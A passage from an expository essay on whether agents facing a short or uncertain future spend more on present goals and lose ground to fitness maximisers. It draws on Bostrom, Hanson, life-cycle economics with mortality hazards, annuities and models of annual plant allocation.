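# Whether agents that expect a short future spend on present goals, and whether they then lose to fitness maximisers

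## What is the choice between spending and growing, and what counts as losing?

An agent can spend its resources on things it values now or use them to gain more resources for later. Households face this choice when they decide how much to save, and firms when they decide how much profit to reinvest. Biologists study a version of it in organisms, which divide limited energy between staying alive and reproducing. "Agent" here covers all of these, as well as states, lineages and computer programs, so long as they hold resources and act.

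An agent that may soon cease to exist has less reason to save, since it may never enjoy what it saves. But it may also have rivals that spend only on growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson have both argued that such rivals could come to dominate the far future.

### Two agents and a slow leak

In a simple example, two agents each hold 100 units of resources. Whatever they reinvest grows by 5 per cent a year, the growth rate r. The first agent reinvests everything. The second uses up 1 per cent of its holdings each year on things it values, such as music or the upkeep of a temple. This is present spending, meaning resources that go on current goals and therefore do not grow. The second agent's holdings grow at 4 per cent instead of 5. With continuous compounding, their holdings change as follows.

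| Year | Agent that reinvests everything | Agent that spends 1% a year | Spender's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 50 | 1,218 | 739 | 38% |
| 100 | 14,841 | 5,460 | 27% |
| 200 | 2.2 million | 298,000 | 12% |
| 500 | 7.2 trillion | 49 billion | 0.7% |

After five centuries, the spender owns nearly half a billion times what it started with, but less than a hundredth of the total. If c is the yearly rate of present spending, the spender's share after t years is 1/(1 + e^(ct)). This share depends only on the product of c and t, not on the growth rate r, so spending 4 per cent a year for a century reduces it as much as spending 1 per cent a year for four centuries. The spender's holdings shrink only if c is larger than r. An agent that spent 6 per cent a year against 5 per cent growth would go from 100 units to 37 in a century.

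Biologists find the same curve when strains of microbes compete. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) distinguish absolute fitness, which predicts how a strain's own numbers will change and so bears on extinction, from relative fitness, which predicts how its share will change against another strain. They note that a strain's share, x, typically follows a logistic path, an S-shaped curve on which the log odds, log(x/(1 − x)), follow a straight line over time. For the spender above, the log odds fall by 0.01 every year. The loss is easy to miss at first, because the spender still has 47.5 per cent after ten years.

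Biologists use "fitness" for several quantities, which *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) builds up from births and deaths. If individuals give birth at rate b and die at rate d, each leaves b/d offspring on average, while the lineage as a whole grows at rate b − d. With b at 0.2 and d at 0.1, each individual leaves two offspring on average and the lineage grows at 10 per cent per unit of time. If both rates double, individuals still leave two offspring each, but the lineage grows at 20 per cent. The growth rate is the relevant measure when agents compete over their shares at some future date. A fitness maximiser is therefore an agent that puts all its resources into its own long-run growth or replication. An agent with other goals ultimately wants something besides growth, whether it spends resources on that now or later.

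Maximising long-run growth can mean growing more slowly in good years. Smith and colleagues describe annual plants in a place with occasional droughts, where seedlings that sprout in a drought year leave no offspring. A strain whose seeds all sprout at once does best in good years but dies out in the first drought, so a strain that keeps some seeds dormant can win over time. A fitness maximiser may therefore spend on reserves, insurance and defence, or on a lavish feast if it wins allies worth more than the food.

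The remaining quantity is the hazard rate, h, which is the chance per year that an agent ends, given that it has survived so far. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it for equipment as the probability of failure within a short interval, given no earlier failure, divided by the interval's length as that length shrinks towards zero. It lists "force of mortality" as another name. If the hazard is constant, the expected remaining time is 1/h. An agent with a constant hazard of 2 per cent a year will last fifty more years on average, however old it is, and has a 37 per cent chance of surviving all fifty.

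### Bostrom's two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked whether competition could gradually eliminate everything people care about. He challenged the optimistic view that evolution will keep producing things worth having because it has produced minds and culture so far. He argued that nobody has good grounds for ruling out the bad outcome, though he did not predict it.

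One of his two scenarios, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", starts from the activities that people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, friendship and sport. People have a taste for these because it was adaptive in the past, but it may not stay adaptive. Perhaps "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" will be adaptive instead, and the agents willing to do it will multiply faster than the others. In his other, more extreme scenario, minds outsource more and more of their functions to specialised modules until no conscious being remains.

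People today survive without maximising their fitness. Bostrom argues that this is because humanity is in an evolutionary disequilibrium. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly any men do. Human tastes haven't caught up with modern conditions, and human reproduction is slow, so for the past two centuries economies have outgrown populations and left a surplus to spend. Both limits on population growth could disappear. Bostrom's main example is uploads, computer emulations of particular human brains, which could copy themselves almost at once and might double in number within days. He points out that unchecked copying grows exponentially, while the resources within reach of a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would grow only polynomially. Average income would then fall towards subsistence.

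Bostrom also considers a more hopeful possibility, that play might survive because it advertises qualities that are hard to see directly. A peacock's extravagant tail shows its strength because a weak bird couldn't carry one, and human art and wit may work in a similar way. He gives three reasons for doubt. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and advanced beings may not reproduce sexually. They may also be able to have an auditor certify their qualities, using fewer resources than display would take. And some extravagant displays have little intrinsic value, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying great quantities of their own wealth. These points weaken the hope but don't defeat it. How much of what people value helps or harms fitness is an empirical question that neither side can settle by argument alone.

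Bostrom calls the agents that keep consciousness and their hobbies *eudaemonic*, from the Greek for flourishing. They are one kind of agent with goals other than maximising fitness. He describes two things that could happen when they compete with fitness maximisers. In the first, the maximisers gradually obtain all the eudaemonic agents' resources, and the eudaemonic agents die out. In the second, the eudaemonic agents survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up a shrinking share of the population and control a shrinking share of its wealth.

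The agent in the table loses in the second sense but never in the first. An agent loses in the second sense if it steadily diverts any resources from growth while its rival diverts none, and the competition lasts long enough. It loses in the first sense only if it spends faster than it grows or someone takes its property. Bostrom thinks expropriation is quite likely and doubts that the weaker party could prevent it forever.

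An owner of 49 billion units might reasonably not mind the second kind of loss, a falling share. Bostrom still calls the outcome a disaster, because the maximisers would take up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Elsewhere in the same paper he allows that fitness maximisers might do good on balance if they enlarged the total by enough, since what matters is the quantity of resources that eudaemonic agents end up with. The two remarks are compatible because the effect of a falling share depends on whether the total has a limit. An agent's wealth can rise while its share falls, but only as long as the total keeps growing. After that, a falling share means a falling holding, and the second kind of loss starts to turn into the first.

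Bostrom also asks why a free market wouldn't strike a sensible balance between consumption and investment on its own. He sees three obstacles. Maximisers might steal, either openly or by bending the law. The eudaemonic agents' own values might drift over time or fail to pass to their offspring. And if everyone would like eudaemonic life to continue but no one's contribution makes a noticeable difference, each may leave it to others to contribute. His remedies depend on a power strong enough to set the terms of competition for everyone.

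Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes one large-scale historical case of displacement, the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support more people, and they tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, even though early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than they were. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" when competition leads to an outcome that almost no one would have chosen.

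The case shows that a way of life can lose even if it is better for the people living it. It is weaker evidence about thrift, since the foragers' trouble was low yield per acre, not consuming what they might have invested. Foragers who took up the plough survived but lost their old way of life, an outcome that falls between Bostrom's two senses of losing. Bostrom mentions something close to this when he says that some eudaemonic agents may last only by losing their inclinations or permanently suppressing them.

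Assadi also gives reasons for hesitation. Many practices that look like competitive handicaps are widespread today, and constitutions and religions have shaped societies for centuries without obviously being the most efficient available. But he suspects that this freedom to be inefficient is temporary. Incomes are far above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for selection to eliminate less efficient institutions before conditions shift again, but neither condition has to last.

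### Hanson on what selection will make agents want

Bostrom's argument is about which agents survive, while Hanson has spent longer on what the survivors would want. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson asked whether evolutionary pressure would change the values of future people, and a year later he had a model in which it does.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonists spreading from star to star. A "seed" lands at a star, builds up resources and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it. If colonists vary enough in their values, and are free to act on them for long enough, those at the very front must be travelling at the highest average speed that a lineage can sustain, because anyone slower has fallen behind. We can therefore work out how frontier colonists behave without knowing what the first colonists wanted.

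Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, concluded that colonists at the edge devote few resources to luxuries, since those resources could go into faster growth or travel. He also assumed that invading a settled star usually takes more resources than it yields. A slower colonist therefore keeps its home but misses out on new stars, which is close to Bostrom's second sense. Hanson claimed only that these assumptions had at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants.

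*On Evolved Values* (Hanson 2021) generalises the claim beyond spaceships. Selection favours creatures that do whatever leaves more descendants in the long run. Humans do this clumsily, through habits and desires whose purpose they mostly don't see. Hanson argues that in varied and changing surroundings, a creature would do better to hold the aim directly and reason from it. He expects that with enough further evolution, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, would know that they value having more descendants. He expects this under most political systems. A government that decides who may reproduce would change what selection favours, and its subjects would evolve to win its approval.

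Hanson accepts that a person may not care about winning this evolutionary competition and may prefer to use present means for present values. Tendencies like that person's then become a declining fraction of future behaviour. He thinks the same applies to altruists. If someone builds a useful bridge and reproduces less in the long run as a result, bridge-building becomes rarer among those who come later. The only way he sees to avoid this is for a strong civilisation-wide government to stop evolution or slow it drastically. He thinks this is too risky, since a civilisation frozen in that way might slowly rot.

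Hanson has since softened one part of this. In *More On Evolved Values* he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. Part of an agent could pursue long-run influence while its conscious mind professed other values, more or less sincerely, to show which allies it stands with. Evolved values might then look less alien than he first supposed, but he still expects the underlying aim to be long-run influence.

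Hanson doesn't give enough support for the inference that an agent that does not value descendants above all will decline. An agent's share falls when it leaves less behind than its rivals, and having other goals is only one possible cause of that. An agent with other goals keeps its share if, at least for now, it invests exactly as a fitness maximiser would.

### Two questions with separate answers

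Bostrom and Hanson both assume that some agents spend. A short expected future is one possible reason. Does expecting a short future lead an agent to spend more now, and does that spending cause the agent to lose its place, in either of Bostrom's senses?

Whether an agent spends depends on what it believes and wants, but whether it then loses depends on what actually happens: how long the contest runs, whether rivals spend as well, and whether anyone respects property. Suppose the second agent in the table faces a hazard of 2 per cent a year and so begins its 1 per cent spending. If it lasts the fifty years it can expect on average, its share falls from 50 to 38 per cent. This is a real loss but far from elimination, because the effect of its spending has little time to compound. If the first agent faces the same hazard and responds in the same way, the shares stay at 50 per cent. An agent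 can also lose without spending anything, if a stronger neighbour robs it.

An agent loses the most when it wrongly expects a short future. If it spends because it expects to be gone in fifty years, but is still there after five hundred, it ends up with 0.7 per cent.

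## How much does a chance of ending raise present spending?

The spender in the earlier table gave up 1 per cent of its holdings every year by assumption. An agent that sets its own rate must consider that it may not exist long enough to use what it saves. Economists have worked out this choice for people living off their savings, and biologists have done so for plants that must set seed before the season ends. The results below assume an agent that cares only about what happens while it exists.

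### Why a hazard works like impatience

Economists usually start from Menahem Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). Most earlier models of saving fixed the saver's date of death. Yaari made the date random and multiplied the value of each future benefit by the chance of being alive to receive it. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht). A benefit fifty years away therefore counts for less than 0.005 per cent of its full value at a hazard of 20 per cent a year, compared with 37 per cent at the 2 per cent hazard in the earlier example.

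*Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (Bommier, 2007) explains where these weights come from. Suppose that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments, and that the agent averages this total over all the dates on which it might die. A pleasure planned for year 30 adds to the total only in lives that last at least thirty years, so its weight in the average is the chance of living that long.

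An agent may also value later benefits less merely because they are later. This pure time preference, at a rate of ρ per year, contributes a weight of e^(−ρt). Multiplying it by the survival weight e^(−ht) gives e^(−(ρ + h)t), so the hazard adds to the time preference. An agent with a 5 per cent hazard and no time preference makes the same plans as an immortal one whose time preference is 5 per cent. In *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality*, Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012) credit Yaari with giving a rigorous basis to a remark by the economist Irving Fisher, who in 1930 described an ageing person who wonders "why shouldn't I enjoy myself during the few years that remain?"

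### The share of its holdings that an agent spends

How much a chance of ending raises present spending depends on the agent's curvature, γ, which measures how quickly extra spending loses value to it. Economists commonly write the value of spending at rate c as c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or as log c when γ is 1, so one more unit of spending is worth c^(−γ). At γ = 1, doubling spending halves the value of a further unit. At γ = 2, it cuts that value to a quarter, so the agent much prefers steady spending to spending that swings between high and low. At γ = 0, every unit is worth the same, and the agent doesn't mind how unevenly its spending is spread over time.

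Suppose the agent holds back one unit for a year. The unit grows at rate r, while the agent discounts the later benefit at ρ + h. If r is larger, waiting pays, and the agent moves some spending from now to later. Later spending then becomes more plentiful and an extra unit of it less valuable. The agent stops moving spending when the worth of an extra unit falls by r − ρ − h per year, which exactly offsets the gain from waiting. Each 1 per cent rise in spending lowers that worth by γ per cent, so spending must grow each year at the rate

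(r − ρ − h)/γ.

Hurd, McFadden and Gan describe this as a common formulation. A negative value means that spending falls from year to year.

To get from growth to the level of spending takes one more step. With a constant hazard the agent never ages, and its prospects next year differ from today's only in the size of its holdings. In *Consumption, Investment, and Healthcare with Aging* (2019), such a household is "essentially forever young" and spends a constant proportion of its wealth. Wealth must then grow at the same rate as spending. But wealth also grows at r minus the share spent, so the share spent each year is r − (r − ρ − h)/γ, which rearranges to

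(ρ + h − (1 − γ)r)/γ.

The table applies the two formulas to an agent with no pure time preference whose invested resources grow by 10 per cent a year. The figures in brackets show how fast its holdings grow or shrink while it survives.

| Curvature γ | No hazard | Hazard 2% (50 years expected) | Hazard 20% (5 years expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no optimum | no optimum | 30% (−20%) |
| 1 | no optimum | 2% (+8%) | 20% (−10%) |
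| 2 | 5% (+5%) | 6% (+4%) | 15% (−5%) |

When γ = 1, the agent spends a share equal to ρ + h, which here is just the hazard h, whatever the growth rate.

At γ = 2, an agent with a 2 per cent hazard spends 6 per cent of its holdings a year, three times as much as the agent with γ = 1. The hazard accounts for only one percentage point of this. The agent would spend 5 per cent even without a hazard, because it expects to be much richer later and would rather enjoy some of that wealth now. In general, each percentage point of hazard adds 1/γ percentage points of spending, so agents with high γ respond least to the hazard, even when they spend a lot.

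As curvature (γ) rises, spending moves towards r, the rate that would keep holdings level. Spending rises from 2 per cent to 6 at the low hazard, and falls from 30 per cent to 20 and then 15 at the high hazard. An observer would therefore need to know an agent's curvature as well as its spending to infer its expected lifespan.

The entries marked "no optimum" are those where the formula gives a zero or negative share. For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 and a hazard of 2 per cent delays its whole spending plan by ten years. Its holdings grow 2.72 times, which makes the plan 1.65 times as valuable, and it has an 82 per cent chance of surviving the wait. The delay therefore raises the plan's expected value by about 35 per cent. Each further ten-year delay raises it by the same proportion, so any plan can be improved by delaying it, although an agent that delayed for ever would get nothing.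 In *Consumption, Investment, and Healthcare with Aging*, the condition that rules this out is that the share spent be positive. For this agent, that requires a hazard above 5 per cent.

The agent's holdings grow if r exceeds ρ + h and shrink if r is lower, while the curvature γ affects only the speed. An agent whose hazard is well below the growth rate can therefore spend every year and still grow richer, though at γ = 2 it reinvests less than half of its returns. If the agent has no pure time preference, it runs down its capital only when its expected remaining time, 1/h, is shorter than 1/r, which is ten years here.

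### What annuities change

An agent that expects to last five years may still leave a great deal behind. With γ = 1 and a 20 per cent annual hazard, its holdings when it ends will average two-thirds of what it started with. It keeps this reserve because it might live for decades. If it ends sooner, the reserve is wasted unless the agent cares who inherits it.

In a fair annuity, many agents facing the same hazard pool their holdings, and the survivors divide what the others leave. Each survivor then earns r + h on its holdings, 30 per cent a year in this example. Putting r + h in place of r in the formula for the growth of spending gives (r + h − ρ − h)/γ, so the hazard cancels. Yaari included this case, and Barro and Friedman's *On Uncertain Lifetimes* (1977) gives a simple proof for a world without interest. If a person has an even chance of being alive next year, a meal next year is worth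 half as much to them now, but a contract that delivers the meal only if they are alive also costs half as much. The person therefore plans to eat equally well in both years. Barro and Friedman conclude that an uncertain lifetime is no reason for impatience when people can buy perfect insurance.

An annuity cancels the hazard's effect on how spending changes over time, but not its effect on the level of spending. With γ = 2 and a hazard of 20 per cent, an agent without an annuity spends 15 per cent of its holdings a year, and they shrink by 5 per cent. With an annuity, it spends 25 per cent and its holdings grow by 5 per cent, as they would if it were immortal. It can do both because the holdings of members who die go to those who survive. The pool loses a fifth of its members a year, and its total holdings shrink by 15 per cent. The annuity therefore lets the group consume what its members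 would otherwise have left unspent when they died.

*Yaari's LifeCycle Model in the 21st Century* (Milevsky, 2011) gives figures for a more realistic case, a 65-year-old retiree with $100 in savings and a return of 2.5 per cent after inflation. The hazard of death rises from 0.8 per cent a year at 65 to 32 per cent at 100. A retiree who puts everything into a fair annuity spends $6.33 a year for life, whatever the curvature γ. Without an annuity, the best spending rate at 65 is $6.33 a year for γ = 1, $4.61 for γ = 4 and $4.12 for γ = 8.

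*Swimming with Wealthy Sharks* (2018) shows that a person with γ = 1 and no annuity starts at the annuity's level, which is why the first figure matches it, and then cuts spending in proportion to the chance of having survived that long. This retiree would be down to $3.63 at 85, an age that 57 per cent reach. The retiree with γ = 4 starts lower but cuts spending more slowly, to $4.01 at 85. A person who greatly fears poverty in old age behaves much as if they expected to live longer than the mortality tables suggest.

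Annuities have limits. An insurer can't pay out after a disaster that destroys the insurer too, and some investments, such as skills, can't be pooled because they are lost when the agent dies. In Barro and Friedman's model, skills cost something to acquire and raise a person's income for life. Even with perfect insurance and no interest, people acquire skills only until the yearly return on the last unit falls to one divided by their expected length of life. Someone who expects to live fifty more years will take on training that returns 2 per cent of its cost a year, while someone who expects five will require 20 per cent. A short future thus discourages investment in skills even where annuities have removed its effect on how people spread their spending over time.

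### Risk about the length of life

So far a higher hazard has meant a shorter expected life. In 1977 the economists David Levhari and Leonard Mirman asked how saving changes if the length of life becomes more uncertain while its average stays the same. Saving can rise or fall. To show why, the next table compares the initial spending of an agent that will last exactly five years with that of an agent whose constant hazard gives it five years on average, again with 10 per cent growth and no pure time preference.

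| Curvature γ | Exactly five years | Five years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |

With γ = 2 the agent mainly wants to avoid running out. When the date is uncertain it may last much longer than five years, so it keeps more in reserve. With γ = 0.5 it is willing to spend little early and a lot at the end, but only if it is sure to be there, so an uncertain date makes it spend more early on. At γ = 1 the two motives cancel exactly, though only because ρ is zero here. With a pure time preference of 5 per cent, that agent would spend 23 per cent if its date were fixed and 25 per cent if it were uncertain.

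An agent may also be unsure of its future hazard and learn about it over time, for example through news of a treatment or an epidemic. Huang and colleagues compare two retirees with the same survival odds as seen from today. The first already knows how the hazard will develop, and the second finds out over time. At the start, the second retiree spends at least as much as the first if γ is above 1, the same if γ is 1, and no more than the first if γ is below 1. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the second retiree's ability to react, for example by cutting back later if a long life starts to look likely. The effect was relatively minor in their numerical examples.

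Bommier questions the more basic step of adding h to ρ. Yaari sums the value of separate moments, which rules out an agent that dislikes risk about how its life goes as a whole. Bommier assumes such a dislike and removes pure time preference. An agent that can't avoid the risk of dying young will then want to enjoy itself early, to avoid a life that is both short and poor.

Suppose an agent is certain to live through this year and has an even chance of living through the next. It can have a year worth 3 followed by a year worth 1, or a year worth 1 followed by a better year. If it maximises the expected sum of its years' values, it will accept the poor year first only if the next year is worth at least 5. If it maximises the expected square root of that sum, which is one way of being risk-averse, the next year must be worth at least about 6.5. The risk-averse agent therefore discounts next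 year by more than the chance of dying, although it has no pure time preference.

Bommier proves that the two theories can fit the same behaviour almost perfectly as long as mortality stays as it is, so researchers can't distinguish them by studying people who all face the same risks. Their predictions differ when mortality changes, because an extra point of hazard always adds one point to the discount rate in Yaari's model but can add considerably more in Bommier's. The first table may therefore understate how strongly an agent reacts to learning that its future has become shorter.

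### A deadline known in advance

An agent with a constant hazard spends at a constant rate because its expected time left never changes. With a known deadline, the time left shrinks every day, and the best plan can be completely different.

Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time*, modelled an annual plant, which lives for a single growing season. The plant can use what it produces to grow more leaves and stems, which let it produce more, or to make seed. Within the season, seed counts as present spending because it adds nothing to further growth. Cohen found that the plant yields the most seed by the last day if it puts everything into growth until a certain date and everything into seed after that.

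Suppose each unit of the plant's body produces r units of new material a day. A unit added to the body with τ days left can then produce rτ units of seed before the end, while a unit put directly into seed yields one. Growth is the better use as long as rτ is above 1, so the plant should switch to seed when the time left falls to 1/r days. Cohen's full formula also counts material that the plant recovers from its leaves at the end to make seed, which moves the switch a little later.

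In a 100-day season with growth of 10 per cent a day, the plant should switch from growth to seed on day 90. By then it is about 8,100 times its original size, and over the last ten days it makes its own weight in seed. Switching ten days earlier would yield 26 per cent less seed, and switching five days later 18 per cent less. A plant that divided its production equally between growth and seed all season would make under 2 per cent of the best yield.

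Cohen's rule is the same as Barro and Friedman's rule for skills. In both, an investment that is lost when its owner dies is worth making only if it returns at least what went into it in the time left. At 10 per cent growth a year, an agent that wanted only the largest total by a known date a century away would reinvest everything for the first ninety years, and its behaviour during that time would be indistinguishable from a fitness maximiser's.

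The plant can wait so long because only its total seed production counts, and spreading production over the season would gain it nothing. For agents with curvature, a deadline changes spending less sharply, both far from the end and close to it. With γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, an agent that will never end spends 5 per cent of its holdings a year. A certain end in a hundred years raises that to 5.03 per cent, one in fifty years to 5.4 per cent, and one in five years to 23 per cent. A distant deadline raises spending much less than a constant hazard with the same expected time to the end, because the agent is certain to survive the near future. A hazard of 2 per cent a year adds one percentage point to this agent's spending rate, while a fixed end after fifty years adds less than half a point.

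The plant also needs time to convert its production into seed. An agent with money can spend it in an afternoon, so with no curvature it might as well wait until the last afternoon. Kosowsky (2024), in *Reinterpreting Delay and Procrastination*, considers a reason to start earlier, which is that good opportunities to spend arrive at random. His example is a funding agency whose budget expires on a fixed date and which never knows when the next proposal will arrive. Well before the date, it can be selective and spread its money over the proposals it expects. As the date approaches, each proposal is more likely to be the last, so the agency should give more money to a proposal of the same quality and accept weaker ones. If it can spend only in fixed lumps, the minimum quality it accepts falls to zero at the deadline.

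### When the season may end on any day

Real growing seasons end at an unpredictable time, with the first hard frost or when the soil dries out. Cohen concluded in 1971 that a random end makes the best switch from growth to seed production gradual, and more gradual the more the season varies. King and Roughgarden (1982), in *Graded allocation between vegetative and reproductive growth for annual plants*, showed that the strategy that does best over many years includes a period in which the plant grows and sets seed at the same time.

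The gradual switch depends on how good and bad years combine. Suppose, with the same 10 per cent daily growth, that half of all seasons end on day 80 and half on day 100. A plant that switches on day 90 makes 8,100 units of seed in a long season and none in a short one. One that switches on day 74 makes about 4,250 in a long season and 980 in a short one. The late switcher has the higher average, 4,050 against roughly 2,600. But if a short season affects all plants at once, the first one wipes out every late switcher. Success over many years depends on the product of the yearly yields, and a plant that maximises this product acts as though it had logarithmic utility, γ = 1. *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction* describes the same trade-off, in which the logarithmic plan gives up some average yield for less variation and a lower risk of extinction.

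If early death strikes individual plants independently, it is much less of a threat to late switchers. Grazing animals might kill half of them in a year, but the other half would leave more than enough seed to make up for the loss. *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness* (Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a constant proportion of seeds survives, the effective curvature equals the correlation between the lifetimes of plants of the same type. This correlation is 0 if the plants die independently and 1 if they all die together.

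In the model, the season has a safe stretch and then a dangerous one, in which every possible last day is equally likely. Plants that die independently still switch from growth to seed all at once, so a random season length does not by itself make the change gradual. If growth is proportional to size, they switch when the latest possible end is 2/r away. The average time left at that point is 1/r, which is Cohen's rule applied to the average. Plants that die together begin to set seed earlier. If the dangerous stretch is long enough, they then put a rising fraction of production into seed, and they stop growing altogether about 2.8/r before the latest possible end.

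At very high curvature the mixed period disappears again. In one case from Koshkin and colleagues, with 40 safe days followed by up to 80 dangerous ones, this happened at a curvature of about 4.5. Competition among crowded seedlings can push curvature that high, because it makes a small seed crop almost as good as a large one. The plant then switches completely to making seed before the danger begins.

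A real plant may switch gradually from growth to reproduction for reasons other than hedging against an early end. *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation* (1992) traces the prediction of an all-or-nothing switch to the modelling assumption that growth and reproduction are independent functions competing for the same resources. Koshkin and colleagues list several other causes of mixed growth, even in a season of fixed length, including limits on the size of reproductive organs and a risk of death that depends on the plant's size.

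## Whose end is expected, and which goals outlast it?

The spending formulas so far describe an agent that cares only about its own lifetime. Most people also care about things that may outlast them or end before they die. So how much a short future raises their spending depends on what they expect to end and which of their goals would end with it.

A hypothetical violin maker has 100 units of savings, which grow by 10 per cent a year if she doesn't spend them. She has no pure time preference, her curvature γ is 2, and her hazard of dying is 20 per cent a year, so she expects to live five more years. She wants four things: good dinners, a decent life for her grandchildren, a school where apprentices learn to build violins her way, and a cure for a disease that nobody can yet treat. The table shows whether money she saves today is likely to serve each goal after each of four events.

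| Event | Dinners | Grandchildren | School | Cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her family and school die out, but she lives | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Everyone dies | No | No | No | No |
| She lives, but comes to want other things | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

A private end removes one competitor while its rivals continue, as when the violin maker dies or her family and school die out. A common end is the death of everyone, which also stops the competition. A change in what the violin maker wants is neither kind of end, because she survives and keeps her money, but now spends it on something else, such as racehorses.

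### Heirs who want the same things

If the violin maker cared only about dinners, she would spend 15 per cent of her savings a year, the rate found earlier for this hazard. If she cared only about the school, and could count on her heirs to run it as she would, she would spend 5 per cent, the same as an agent that will never die, because her savings would still be used for her goal after her death. Economists call this kind of saver dynastic because it plans as though the family line were one person with no expected end. With both goals in a single budget, she should bring her dinners forward and leave the school's money to grow.

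The hazard that matters for the school is the yearly chance that her savings stop supporting it, which may be far below her own chance of dying, depending on her heirs. Suppose each heir faces the same 20 per cent hazard as she does, and one in four prefers racehorses to the school. The savings then pass through four owners on average, including her, for five years each, before the school loses them. That is a hazard of 5 per cent a year, for which the formula gives a spending rate of 7.5 per cent. If half the heirs prefer racehorses, the rate rises to 10 per cent. If all of them do, she should spend 15 per cent, the same as if she had no heirs.

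Bostrom listed value drift among the ways eudaemonic agents might be displaced. The figures suggest a further disadvantage, since merely expecting drift already gives agents a reason to spend sooner. The size of this disadvantage depends on the goal. A grandmother who wants her grandchildren to be happy loses nothing if going to the races makes them happiest. The school is more vulnerable because it needs heirs who want one particular thing.

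She could also try to bind her heirs. In *The Afterlife*, lectures later published as *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) describes wills and bequests as attempts to extend a person's agency beyond death. Traditions serve a similar purpose for groups. A flourishing tradition has far more resources for preserving what its members value than any single member, though it too may die out. In the example, a will or a strong tradition of violin making reduces the proportion of heirs who switch to racehorses, so she has less reason to hurry. Heirs do not have to be relatives. Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, traces much of people's concern for later generations to attachments they already have, through love, interest and reciprocity, among other things.

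### Surviving as someone else

A person can lose her goals without dying. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more happy years but erase all her memories and radically alter her character and values. Timmerman uses the case in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* to argue that someone can reasonably regret a change that is good for her overall. The new life may be better than the old one but lack the particular things she had planned for and cared about.

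Suppose she has 100 units of money the night before the treatment. If she wants her present plans carried out, the treatment is as final as death for them, so she should spend the money tonight or put it where her later self can't redirect it. If she cares about her later self's welfare, she should save the money for the sixty years ahead. Timmerman thinks people should care about that later self, at least if its values aren't ones they now find objectionable. The same distinction applies to ordinary saving, where a young radical who expects to become a conservative has good reason to save for her old age but less reason to save for the revolution.

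The difference between these motives is even sharper for copies of a mind. Hanson's *The Age of Em* compares uploading a mind to porting old software to a new machine. Someone could start a copy for an afternoon's work and delete it in the evening. If the violin maker ran such a copy to manage her savings, it would remember her whole life and have all her tastes. If it wanted good dinners for itself, it should empty the account, because it would have only a few hours to enjoy them. But it would have no reason to touch the money if it wanted the school to flourish, because she and her other copies would carry on.

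Both versions of the copy have the same short life, so its length can't explain the difference. Suppose a mind wants a school to flourish and also wants to eat well. Once it is copied, the original and the copy want the same thing for the school, but each wants to eat well itself, so they may compete for the same money. A clan of copies is like a dynasty whose heirs all start with the same values. If its members care mostly about shared projects, their deaths give them hardly any reason to spend on present goals. Their values could still drift apart as they have different experiences.

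### A world that may stop

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, applies the idea of a short future to a simulation that ends for everyone in it. If our rich descendants create many simulations of people like us who don't know they are simulated, each of us may be in one. Detailed simulations take a lot of computing power, so Hanson expects many of them to cover only a limited place and time. His example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for one guest from the future and planned to last a single night. If the guest leaves to wander the city, the simulators may erase everyone at the party and fill the street with new people. A simulated partygoer who saves for retirement wastes her money, because her simulation will end before she retires.

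Hanson argues that people should base decisions on a weighted average over the worlds they might live in, without suggesting that anybody could know they were at such a party. If some of those worlds end early, the average shifts towards the present, and people should care less about the future and "live more for today". He adds that this holds even for someone very unsure how long simulations usually last.

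The possibility of living in a simulation that may end soon does favour spending more now, but the effect may be slight. Suppose the violin maker cares only about her school and trusts her heirs completely, so she spends 5 per cent a year. If she comes to believe there is a 10 per cent chance that her world is a simulation with a hazard of 20 per cent a year, her best spending rate rises to only 5.2 per cent. It rises to 6.5 per cent if she puts the chance at 50 per cent, and reaches 15 per cent only if she is certain. At a 10 per cent chance, a benefit fifty years away keeps 90 per cent of its weight, because she still thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her world will last. The longer her world survives, the less likely it is to be a short-lived simulation.

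Hanson's other advice, by contrast, is to be dramatic, take part in pivotal events and keep the famous people nearby happy, because simulators may keep a world running for longer if it entertains them. If so, the inhabitants can lower their risk of being shut down, but doing so uses resources that could have gone to growth or present consumption. Spending that looks like present consumption, such as a lavish recital, might therefore be an attempt to survive.

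### Whether a common end empties present goals

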